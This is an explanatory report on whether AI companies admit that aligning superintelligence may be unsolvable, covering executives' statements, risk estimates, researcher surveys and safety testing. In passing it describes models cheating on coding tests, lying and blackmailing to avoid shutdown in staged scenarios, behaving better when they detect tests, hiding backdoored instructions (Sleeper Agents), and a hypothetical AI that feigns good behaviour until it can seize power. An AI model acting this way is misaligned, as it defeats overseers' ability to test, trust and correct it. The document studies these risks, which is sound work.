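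Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is blunter still. He wrote it for colleagues at Anthropic and posted a public version on a forum for alignment researchers that November. Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned, and he would expect Anthropic to succeed if all that remained were training away faults that people can easily detect. But he thinks alignment could be as hard as the Apollo programme, or even close to P versus NP, a notoriously difficult question in theoretical computer science. He argues that developers have mostly not met the hard parts yet, because they can still read and understand what their models do and the misbehaviour so far has been easy to spot.

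Unlike the company documents, Hubinger's post gives odds. At the start of 2024 he had estimated the chance that each of three routes to misalignment would prove catastrophic:

- 5 to 10 percent for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text;
- 10 to 15 percent for later training that accidentally brings out a harmful persona;
- 20 to 25 percent for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which rewards a system for gathering money and power.

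By November 2025 he had cut the figure for pre-training to between 1 and 5 percent. He still found the long tasks most worrying but gave no new number for them, and he did not combine the three estimates. The chance that at least one route ends in catastrophe can't be smaller than the largest estimate or bigger than their sum, so by his 2024 estimates it is between 20 and 50 percent, depending on how much the routes overlap.

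Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, doesn't think the work is futile. He calls it a very good plan to get as far as possible and then use AI to do the remaining alignment research, though he also wants people to work on the hard parts now, because a race might leave no time at the end. Replying to a more optimistic reader, he said that using each aligned model to help align the next had a reasonable chance of working. His post shows that someone can say the problem is unsolved and may well stay unsolved, and still think trying is worthwhile. Critics are asking the companies to say something like this where more people would see it.

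### Confidence without a number

Amodei's essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, reached a much wider public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, told Fortune's readers that it was a must-read, though more for the remedies than for the warnings. Amodei calls AI a serious challenge to civilisation and says he wrote the essay to try to jolt people awake. He also writes that people can overcome the risks if they act decisively and carefully, and that "our odds are good".

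He is similarly hopeful about what he calls autonomy risks, the danger that AI systems will act on aims of their own and overpower people. He expects that a mix of alignment training, interpretability, public disclosure of problems, safeguards and legislation can deal with them. He worries most about the legislation and the least responsible companies, so on his account politics and competitors are a bigger obstacle than the science.

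Anthropic's chief executive has said that he thinks the problem is tractable, so readers don't have to infer his view from the company's conduct. In support, he reports that training a model on values and character seems to carry over to new situations surprisingly well, and that researchers can now identify tens of millions of concepts inside Claude and look for signs of deception before a release.

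Amodei also includes evidence that the problem may be hard to solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model so that it no longer believed it was being tested, it behaved worse. He thinks the training process probably contains a vast number of traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late.

He doesn't explain how this evidence adds up to "good" odds, or how good they are. He calls misalignment a real risk "with a measurable probability" but doesn't give a figure. Four months earlier he had put the chance of things going really, really well at 75 percent. Most people would call either 75 or 95 percent good odds in a bet, so a reader who saw only the phrase in the essay couldn't tell that it might be compatible with a one-in-four chance of disaster.

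Amodei's other long essay of 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that governments regulate the most capable models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside examiners would test each model for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block any model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei thinks much tougher measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material and threatens humanity as a whole, but he doesn't want to get ahead of the evidence. He gives no odds and doesn't say whether alignment can be solved.

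Amodei's comparison with aircraft nonetheless suggests that the problem can be solved. An aviation regulator can insist on a safety standard because engineers know how to build planes that meet it. Perhaps no design for a superintelligence would meet any reasonable standard, in which case a regulator doing its job would have to block every one. Amodei's rules allow for that result, but few readers will think of it when the example is an airliner. When he writes near the end that he is optimistic about finding solutions, he is referring to the chance of broad political support.

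In recent statements, OpenAI acknowledges the danger and treats alignment as unfinished work. *AI progress and recommendations* describes the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic. It says that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that "this requires more technical work". In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI hopes for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary so that alignment can keep pace. The same document lists an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals.

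Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to addressing the question in September 2026, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He said the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who grasps the stakes.

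These are serious warnings, but the wording is gentler than in 2023, when OpenAI wrote that it had no solution. "More technical work" might describe any engineering project that is behind schedule, and "keep pace" implies that alignment is already advancing. Pachocki's defences would consist of "powerful, aligned AI", so they depend on solving alignment, which is also the problem that makes them necessary.

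xAI and Meta seem to have published no comparable account of whether anyone could align a superintelligence. Musk's loose percentages are about the danger, and they leave open how far he thinks anyone could reduce it.

### What lawmakers heard

Lawmakers are among the people the companies are accused of reassuring, and one sentence in Amodei's testimony to the US Senate seems to support the accusation. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Judiciary subcommittee that "the abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to approach through policy. He thought it might be best to address them indirectly, by working on more imminent risks as practice.

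He was more candid in the rest of the testimony. He told the senators that the long-term risks, by which he chiefly meant losing control of AI, included at the extreme a threat to humanity as a whole. He called them "at least potentially real" and noted that he had signed the statement on extinction. He proposed that safety tests measure whether systems could escape control. He wrote that strict standards might slow development substantially, because controlling AI was difficult even for developers who put safety first, and that the slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". According to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, he also raised the possible threat to humanity aloud at the hearing. Altman had not mentioned that threat when he addressed Congress the same year.

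Even so, the sentence fits poorly with what Anthropic had published four months before. In *Core views*, the company wrote that AI might transform the world within the coming decade. That is distant only compared with the two or three years in which Amodei expected biological and other misuse risks, which he most wanted the senators to consider. Anthropic had also cautioned that even if developers fixed every fault in existing systems, they shouldn't simply assume that the same methods would solve future problems. Amodei told the senators that near-term risks were good practice but didn't include this caution.

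Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, quotes the sentence as an example of how Amodei talks to lawmakers. He connects it with a similar complaint he made in 2024 to Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders. But Amodei testified on 25 July 2023, so the sentence isn't evidence that he kept using such language after Bensinger objected to it.

Press coverage followed Amodei's emphasis. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) mentioned the longer-term risks to humanity but gave most prominence to his medium-term warning.

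One hearing is thin evidence of what a company tells governments in general. Anthropic also has a web page, *Policy*, that introduces its views to policymakers. In mid-2026 the page mentioned loss of control once, in a list with biological weapons and cyber operations. It gave no odds, did not mention extinction, and devoted far more space to the electricity that data centres use. It did call for independent testing and acknowledge that companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether their systems are safe. But it did not mention that Anthropic's chief executive sees a 25 percent chance of things going very badly.

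### The dispute about tone

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable" because other companies or authoritarian countries would carry on. He proposes that democracies deny chips to those countries for a few years and use the resulting lead to build powerful AI more carefully. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the essay strongly implies that Anthropic "has this covered", meaning that it would not impose an unreasonable amount of risk if it had a small lead over its competitors. Greenblatt doesn't believe that, and he expects that many of Anthropic's own safety staff don't either.

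Taken literally, the passage is about democratic countries, and Amodei doesn't claim in it that Anthropic could align a superintelligence in the time available. But he doesn't say how much time the careful approach needs, or what should happen if the lead runs out first. He is also optimistic about autonomy risks elsewhere in the essay, so Greenblatt's reading is fair. Greenblatt's remark about the staff is a guess, though Hubinger's post supports it a little.

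Greenblatt also wishes Amodei would separate what a reasonable government should do from what he thinks current politics will allow. When Amodei recommends modest rules, readers can't easily tell whether he thinks they would be enough or thinks nothing stronger could pass, and only the first would be reassuring.

Other critics dislike the essay's opening, where Amodei warns against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the passage "asymmetric bothsidesism" and an attempt to look like the sensible middle ground. Amodei later responds to the pessimists' argument, saying that they mistake a vague conceptual story for proof. But by then he has already portrayed many of the people who doubt that the problem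 is tractable as cranks, which makes their question easier to dismiss.

Bensinger wants to judge a company by the average of its statements, weighted by how visible the company tries to make each one. He argues that the impression Anthropic leaves on the public matters, even if anyone who searches can find frightening quotations from the company. He points out that Amodei gave his 25 percent figure only when an interviewer asked for it, and that Anthropic has no urgent warning on its front page. He thinks a company that endangers everyone needs to do far more than answer honestly when questioned.

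Defenders reply that the companies have said they are extremely worried, and cite the 25 percent figure as proof. They say the companies haven't called the situation hopeless because they don't think it is, and that Bensinger is treating a factual disagreement as a failure to communicate. Bensinger answers that he never asked anyone to call the situation hopeless, and that a company can believe it has a real chance of aligning superintelligence and still owe the public a much louder warning. He is right that the two are compatible, as Hubinger's post shows.

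The documents themselves give each side something.

| Document | Main audience | Claim about solvability | Odds attached to the claim | Prominence | Bearing on the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Core views on AI safety*, 2023 | General readers | Anywhere from very easy to impossible | None | Announcement on Anthropic's website | Contradicts it |
| *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023 | Machine-learning researchers and the public | No solution yet, but "tractable" | None, though with a four-year goal | Company announcement with a large pledge | Supports it in part |
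| Amodei's testimony, 2023 | US senators | Control is difficult, and a slowdown may be necessary | None | Senate hearing; Bloomberg's headline was about weapons | Mixed |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025 | Researchers | A roadmap; new risks from superintelligence left for later | None in the summary | Long technical paper | Contradicts it |
| *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025 | Anthropic staff, then alignment researchers | Unsolved and possibly very hard | 20–25% for the most worrying route to catastrophe (2024 estimate) | Specialist forum | Contradicts it |
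| *The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026 | The public and policymakers | People can overcome the risks | "Good", no figure | Amodei's own website; national press | Supports it in part |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026 | Policymakers | None stated; compares AI with aircraft | None | Amodei's own website; featured on Anthropic's policy page | Supports it weakly |
| Anthropic's *Policy*, mid-2026 | Governments | None stated | None | Company website | Supports it weakly |
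| *AI progress and recommendations* | General readers | Control "requires more technical work" | None | OpenAI's website | Supports it weakly |

The defenders are right that the companies have not hidden the possibility of failure. Anthropic described on its website a scenario in which the problem can't be solved, and Google DeepMind published a long list of what it can't yet do.

Bensinger's complaint is more persuasive when applied to where the companies admit their doubts. Hubinger gave numerical estimates of the chance of technical failure in a forum post for specialists, while Amodei's widely read essay said only that the odds of success were "good". But Anthropic also expressed doubts to general readers in *Core views*, and OpenAI addressed its most confident claim to machine-learning experts, the people best placed to doubt it. The date may matter as much as the audience. The two announcements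 in which the companies told a general audience outright that nobody had a solution both come from 2023, when the companies were much smaller businesses.

The average also depends on how visibility is measured. Bensinger weights statements by how visible the company tries to make them, which suits a judgement of its candour. The public's beliefs depend on how visible a statement actually becomes, which the company doesn't control. Amodei's 25 percent, for instance, spread widely although he hadn't volunteered it. Nobody seems to have calculated the average using either measure.

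## Whether the problem can be solved at all, and what a single probability hides

In 2023 OpenAI called the alignment of superintelligence tractable, while Anthropic allowed that it might be impossible. They may not have been answering the same question. People who ask whether anyone can solve the problem can mean at least four things:

- **In principle:** is there any way to build a superintelligence that reliably does what people intend?
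- **With present methods:** can developers get there by improving the techniques they already use?
- **In time:** will researchers finish before somebody builds the system?
- **At the first attempt:** will the result be sound enough to trust when a failure could be permanent?

Someone can say yes to one of these and no to the rest. MIRI's researchers are among the best-known pessimists in the field, yet MIRI's *The Problem* accepts that there should in principle be ways to build a safe superintelligence, which it calls "a long-term hope". MIRI thinks the field is nowhere near able to give such a system the right goals, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in aggressively and soon.

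Some people think "solve" is the wrong word for alignment. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to raising a child or staying married, which nobody finishes. It describes alignment as ongoing work because people and AI systems change, and because people disagree about whose wishes the systems should follow. A commenter replies that a system able to handle that work would itself be a solution. But if alignment is partly ongoing work, a developer who succeeds at the first attempt still has to keep its systems aligned afterwards.

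### Three people who all say 25 percent

A single figure for the risk of catastrophe doesn't answer any of the four questions. Take three imaginary people. Ana thinks there is a 24 percent chance that the problem is intractable. If it is, she expects disaster with 90 percent probability, and if it isn't, with 5 percent. Her overall risk is

0.24 × 0.90 + 0.76 × 0.05 = 0.216 + 0.038 = 0.254

or about 25 percent. Ben is certain that the problem is tractable but sees a one-in-four chance that a careless developer will botch it. Carla is also certain that people could solve it, and she trusts developers to be careful, but she sees a one-in-four chance that superintelligence will arrive before the solution does. If an interviewer asked for their p(doom), all three would give the same answer.

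They would want different things from a government. The table treats Ana's 5 percent as the risk of carelessness.

| Person | Source of the 25 percent | Risk left if rules ended all carelessness | Risk left if researchers had all the time they could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The problem may be intractable | About 22% | About 25% |
| Ben | A developer may be careless | 0% | 25% |
| Carla | Time may run out | 25% | 0% |

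Ben should campaign for strict safety rules and Carla for a delay. Ana needs to find out whether the problem can be solved, and she needs the world to be able to stop permanently if it can't.

The headline figure limits how likely its speaker can think it is that the problem is intractable. If someone puts the total risk at 25 percent, expects somebody to build superintelligence, and thinks that building it would be 90 percent likely to end in disaster if the problem is intractable, they can give at most a 28 percent chance that it is. If they think there is only an even chance that anyone builds superintelligence in the period concerned, the limit doubles to 56 percent. Amodei gave no period with his 25 percent.

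He also didn't say how much of the figure is about alignment. Greenblatt, an outsider, guesses that the Anthropic leaders who think actively about misalignment, including Amodei, consider it about five times less likely than he does and rate the danger from totalitarian governments twice as high. If he is right, most of Amodei's 25 percent may have little to do with whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

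The risk also depends on how hard people try to reduce it. Greenblatt has guessed that it is around 40 percent if an AI company makes only a token effort, and 20 percent if the company delays for a year and uses the time well on safety. With international coordination and heavy investment, he thinks it could fall to 7 percent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. One person can therefore hold all three estimates, and a reporter who asks for a single number will get the one for whichever scenario the speaker has in mind.

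*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from under 0.01 percent, for LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond.

### The case that nobody can do it

Yampolskiy first argues that the burden of proof is on those who say AI can be controlled. Computer scientists, he says, normally check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it. He wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could in principle control a generally capable AI. He also points to dozens of known limits from other fields that might apply to AI control.

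The lack of a proof leaves open whether the problem can be solved, and engineers seldom have a proof that something will work before they build it. One known limit is that no procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever do some particular thing. But programmers often prove things about individual programs that they wrote to be checkable. This is only partly comforting for AI, because developers train today's models rather than writing them to be checkable.

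A handful of researchers go further and argue that control is bound to fail. Any controller has to sense what is happening, model it, predict what comes next, compare that with a standard and make a correction. Every step is imperfect, since sensors miss things, models are simpler than the world, and corrections arrive late. They say a population of machines that could maintain and reproduce itself without people would affect the world in more ways than any controller could track.

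These researchers also argue from natural selection that machine parts that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them persist will tend to spread. Hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than the human body does. They conclude that, over enough time, the machines would make the planet unlivable for people, even if nobody had given them a bad goal.

This is an outline of an argument, and its best-known popular version leaves out the formal reasoning. Its proponents accept that all control is incomplete and that what matters is whether people can achieve more control than they need, but they don't estimate either amount. The selection argument also depends on nobody removing the harmful variants, which a capable and well-aligned system might do. And "over enough time" can mean a very long time. A hazard with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each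 year has a 63 percent chance of occurring within a thousand years, but a government couldn't decide what to do this decade from that alone.

They are more persuasive about the history of science. Inventors pursued perpetual motion for centuries. The mathematician David Hilbert spent decades trying to put mathematics on secure foundations before Kurt Gödel proved that it couldn't be done the way Hilbert wanted. Clever people sometimes work for a long time on problems with no solution, so an audience shouldn't take the existence of large alignment teams as evidence that alignment is possible.

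Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) offers a proof that treats alignment as a conversation between a person and a robot about a task that could be in any of D possible states. The two start with different beliefs about which states are likely. They take turns sending messages, each of which lets the other rule out some states. They count as aligned when their estimates of some measure, such as how good an outcome is, differ by no more than a small amount ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

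The theorem shows that they can get there after a number of messages of the order of

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

With M tasks and N participants, the expression becomes MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). The problem is that D, the number of possible states of a task, can be very large. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Going through that many messages at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

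These expressions are upper bounds on the number of messages needed, and a cleverer procedure might need fewer. But Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which rules out any shortcut when the number of tasks or participants grows exponentially. Participants with limited computing power and noisy messages fare exponentially worse.

None of this makes alignment impossible in principle, since the two parties in the model eventually agree with high probability. The obstacle is the amount of communication they need in the hardest cases, where they have no shared starting point. Nayebi cites an earlier result by Scott Aaronson, who proved that two parties with the same initial beliefs need a number of messages that doesn't depend on D. A model trained on human writing probably starts somewhere between these two cases. People with different beliefs can work together because they only have to agree about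 the situations that come up. Nayebi therefore looks for conditions that make alignment more feasible, such as ways to keep the number of states from growing too large.

In another respect the model is too optimistic, because it assumes a cooperative robot. A person and an AI could agree perfectly about what would be good for people while only the person cared about it, which is much closer to what MIRI fears.

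### One chance to get it right

MIRI argues, without relying on any theorem, that developers may have to solve some problems on what it calls the first critical try. Developers make today's AI behave by letting it fail, correcting it and trying again. They can do this because current systems are too weak to do irreparable harm. But some problems may not appear until a system can deceive or overpower people. Developers would then have had no practice on those problems, and a failure might be permanent.

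An AI system that would seize power if it could, but can tell that it is too weak, has reason to behave well and so passes its tests. Nobody can test how it would behave with a real chance of success without giving it that chance. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which a model hid secret instructions during evaluations. The experiment showed that tests can miss a hidden aim, but because the researchers had deliberately trained the instructions into the model, it didn't show that models commonly acquire one.

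If capabilities grow in fairly small steps, as Google DeepMind assumes, working on the last harmless system may be good practice for the first dangerous one. But the two could still behave differently, because only the dangerous one would have the opportunity to do serious harm. Gradual growth may also mean several critical attempts instead of one. If each of ten generations had an independent 2 percent chance of failing irrecoverably, the chance that at least one did would be about 18 percent.

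Optimists add that we already have some evidence about the hard part. Many older arguments assumed that a highly intelligent machine would pursue its goal ruthlessly. Language models, which learn from human writing, have turned out to behave more like people. Training them on long tasks may make them more single-minded, though nobody knows by how much.

Greenblatt thinks researchers can practise more than MIRI suggests. If they can catch misalignment that arises naturally in weaker models, they can try one set of remedies after another. He guesses that in most cases something would work within 32 tries. He says the main difficulty is detection, since a remedy might turn misbehaviour that the tests can catch into a kind they miss. One of Anthropic's critics replied that telling the two kinds apart takes careful conceptual thinking, and bet that the company's decision-makers weren't capable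 of it.

### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, the former head of OpenAI's Superalignment team who now works on alignment at Anthropic, is hopeful about current methods. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable".

Early in 2025, Leike wrote a worried internal memo, which he says didn't age well. Companies were putting their models through much more reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models cheated on coding tests, lied, or blackmailed people in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. In Anthropic's automated audits, one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Over the six months after the memo, these audits found each new Claude model better behaved than the ones before. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. A few fairly simple additions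 to the training almost eliminated one category of misbehaviour, harmful behaviour by models acting as agents.

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Leike's team found and removed a set of training data that had encouraged this in Opus 4.5, and the finished model showed less test awareness and less misalignment. He concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, though he can't say whether this holds for other companies' models.

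This is good evidence that current methods work on current models, and Leike doesn't claim more than that. He calls current alignment work "easy mode" because, as Hubinger also pointed out, people can still understand what the models produce. He considers aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, and reports that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose results are difficult to judge. The later break-ins by AI agents, which Hassabis called warning shots, are another reason not to treat a near-zero score on one set of tests as a forecast.

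He plans to handle superintelligence much as he planned to at OpenAI, by building a model that people can trust to do alignment research and handing the problem over to it. He thinks such a model is close, since Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could a human-level automated researcher, and people would still be able to follow its work.

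The "if" in that argument assumes the problem can be solved in principle, so it won't persuade anyone who shares Yampolskiy's doubts. A commenter on Leike's essay raised a more practical objection. Science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Ten reviewers who each miss a flaw 30 percent of the time will all miss it about six times in a million if their errors are independent, but 30 percent of the time if they always make the same errors. The commenter added that research involves small judgements throughout, down to what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people couldn't check them all.

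Progress can also be real but too slow. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but the improvement hasn't kept up with the stakes. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but each failure does three times the damage, expected harm rises by 50%.

### How long it might take

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be, from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. A contributor to a forum for alignment researchers tried to place the field on this scale by comparing person-years of work. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. The contributor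 thinks alignment is harder than steam-engine safety but probably easier than Apollo, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done.

The guess is very rough, since chatbots supplied most of the person-year figures and the percentage is the contributor's own judgement. Counting person-years also makes sense only if effort is what's missing. P versus NP has had just a few thousand person-years of work, and more staff might not help if the solution needs an idea that nobody has had.

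Even this fairly hopeful contributor doesn't expect the work to finish in time. If 10,000 person-years have been done so far, another 40,000 to 90,000 would remain, which would take 5,000 full-time researchers 8 to 18 years. The contributor wants the field to more than double its growth rate and, if possible, the world to allow more time for the work.

Many people inside the companies also worry about running out of time. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, warned that AI could start improving faster than people can understand or control it. They said society may need "the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to slow down deliberately.

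Greenblatt and the critic who doubted Anthropic's decision-makers also debated online how long a pause to ask for. The critic thought a reasonable person might give as little as a 15 percent chance that alignment is hard enough to need a pause of 10 to 30 years, but that even then it was "pretty crazy" to race as Anthropic does. Greenblatt put the chance at about 5 percent. He said that 15 or even 50 percent wouldn't really change his strategy, because he thought a one-year pause would halve the risk and be much easier to get than a twenty-year one. The critic admitted that the original reasoning, as stated, wasn't very persuasive.

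Some made-up numbers show why Greenblatt's position makes sense. Suppose a campaign for a one-year pause has a 20 percent chance of success, and the pause would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. On average, the campaign would cut the risk by 4 points. Now suppose a twenty-year pause would cut the risk by 35 points, but a campaign for it has a 2 percent chance of success. That campaign would cut the risk by only 0.7 points on average. On these numbers, Ana and Carla might both campaign for the same short pause despite disagreeing about why they need it.

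The reasoning works for a researcher or a small campaign group, which has to treat politics as fixed. But lawmakers and voters decide whether a long pause is possible, so it should matter a great deal to them whether the chance of needing one is 5 percent or 50 percent. They can't learn that from a single figure for the risk of catastrophe.

### What AI researchers think

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. In October 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues to take part in a survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the group paid participants. Of those invited, 2,778 replied, or about 15 percent. The results appeared in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

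One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

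The survey question closest to tractability was about a version of the alignment problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, 41 percent of respondents considered it "a very important problem". More than half thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on now. Perhaps some of them think it is intractable, either now or permanently. The survey seems not to have included a question about how likely anyone is to solve it, so its results can't distinguish Ana's view from Ben's or Carla's.

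The exact percentages are also too uncertain to rely on heavily. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly identical. Worried people may also have been more likely to take part. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano calculated that if they were three times as likely to respond, the true share giving at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster would be about 20 percent, not roughly 40 percent. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had thought little about the effects of superhuman machines had the same median, 5 percent.

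AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but seems not to have published a full report. Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey that may be this one, since it asked about almost the same outcome. If it is, the median at least doubled in a year, to 10 percent or more.

Another survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan et al., 2026), found researchers mostly concerned with nearer dangers, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. More named malicious use (11 percent) or misinformation (9 percent), according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, though more than 3 percent mentioned the control or alignment of advanced AI. This survey had more participants but a response rate of only 4 percent. The two surveys' findings are compatible, despite seeming to conflict, since someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and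 still worry most about misinformation.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But Ana, Ben and Carla could all have been in that majority.

### Does finding out require building more?

Defenders of the companies can reply that nobody knows whether the problem is solvable and that only research can settle the question. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof of tractability before the work begins. The companies can also say that they have learned from new models. Leike's memo looks worse in hindsight because of what his team learned from models that didn't exist when he wrote it, and nobody could have studied blackmail in a model too weak to attempt it.

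But research doesn't always require stronger systems. Nayebi proved theorems about alignment without training any model. Some people who suspect the problem is unsolvable want funders to spend a few million dollars looking for a proof that no solution exists, as a hedge against the far larger sums being spent on the assumption that one does. OpenAI itself said in 2023 that researchers could study much of the problem on existing models. Those models also still have faults to work on, such as their weakness against people who try to trick them.

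MIRI's argument about the first critical try raises a problem both for stopping and for continuing to build. If the worst problems appear only in systems strong enough to be dangerous, researchers who stop at today's models may never see them. But if a developer builds a dangerous system to study those problems, nobody may get a second try. Building to learn therefore makes most sense for a model slightly stronger than current ones but still too weak to do permanent damage, and each new generation narrows the gap between current models and ones that could do such damage. A company that gives this reason for continuing should be able to say how much of that gap it thinks is left and what evidence would make it stop.

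## How safety research, testing and promises to stop reassure

No company can yet show that it could align a superintelligence, but several publish safety research, report test results and say when they would hold a model back. Most of this concerns something narrower than the catastrophe their leaders warn about, such as how today's model behaves in a set of tests. A reader who hears about a large safety team, a good result or a promise to pause may still conclude that the main problem is under control. Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on what the work covered and what the company would have to do after a bad result.

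### Scores that rise with everything else

In July 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, published *Safetywashing*. The paper examines whether common safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measure anything besides a model's general ability.

The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary capability tests, such as tests of general knowledge and mathematics. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of those scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination, which accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation, served as each model's capability score. Finally, they compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark.

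The comparison uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th in capability and 1st, 3rd, 2nd, 4th and 5th on a safety test. Two models are each one place out, so the sum of the squared differences is 2, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. A company could therefore expect a better truthfulness score just by training a bigger model, and could present the improvement as progress on safety. Measures of social bias had a much weaker relation to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

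The improvement is real even if the correlation is high, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more useful and does less harm. But it would have happened anyway, so it is weak evidence of whether safety research is keeping up. It is also poor evidence about superintelligence, where the worry is that a system will know the right answer but have the wrong aims.

Companies have since relied more on tests of how models behave. For example, the automated audits that Jan Leike cited in his case for optimism look for lying and sabotage, which a model can't avoid just by knowing more facts. Stronger models could still get misleadingly good results if they are better at recognising a test, though Leike thought this explained little of the improvement.

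### Safety staff as an advertisement

According to the "align-washing" argument, the alignment work that companies advertise to escape stricter rules also helps them recruit idealistic engineers. The critic who makes this argument complained to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that its job board listed engineering and product jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. Applicants might mistake commercial work for safety work. The nonprofit took down one listing and left most of the others up.

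The critic also worried that some safety researchers have a nearly ceremonial role because they can't hope to keep up with the people making the models more capable. Someone asked in reply whether the public would be better off if the companies spent less on safety or hired people who worried less to do it. Even a ceremonial researcher can see what happens inside the company, keep a record of concerns and talk to capability researchers over lunch. If the company does something flagrantly reckless, an insider can expose it. The critic agreed that this would matter, but only if insiders did speak up. Some former employees have since done so, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon.

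The reassurance is hard to avoid, because a company that takes the danger seriously should hire safety researchers, and the public will notice. The company can still choose how to describe them and whether to say how far their work is from being enough.

### What "very low" risk covers

In October 2025 Anthropic addressed the danger more directly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not completely negligible".

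They gave two general reasons. They were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began, had no consistent dangerous goals. They were also moderately confident that it couldn't reliably carry out complicated sabotage without being caught. Because they didn't think these reasons were enough, they also examined the most plausible routes to disaster one at a time.

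Anthropic had an internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the report. Both saw evidence that the public didn't, and both agreed with the conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The work also led Anthropic to change how it trains models, so that their reasoning is easier to monitor. This is much better evidence than a benchmark score. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes the conclusion as unsurprising but the report as an important precedent, because it was the first time a developer had produced something like a safety case for a model.

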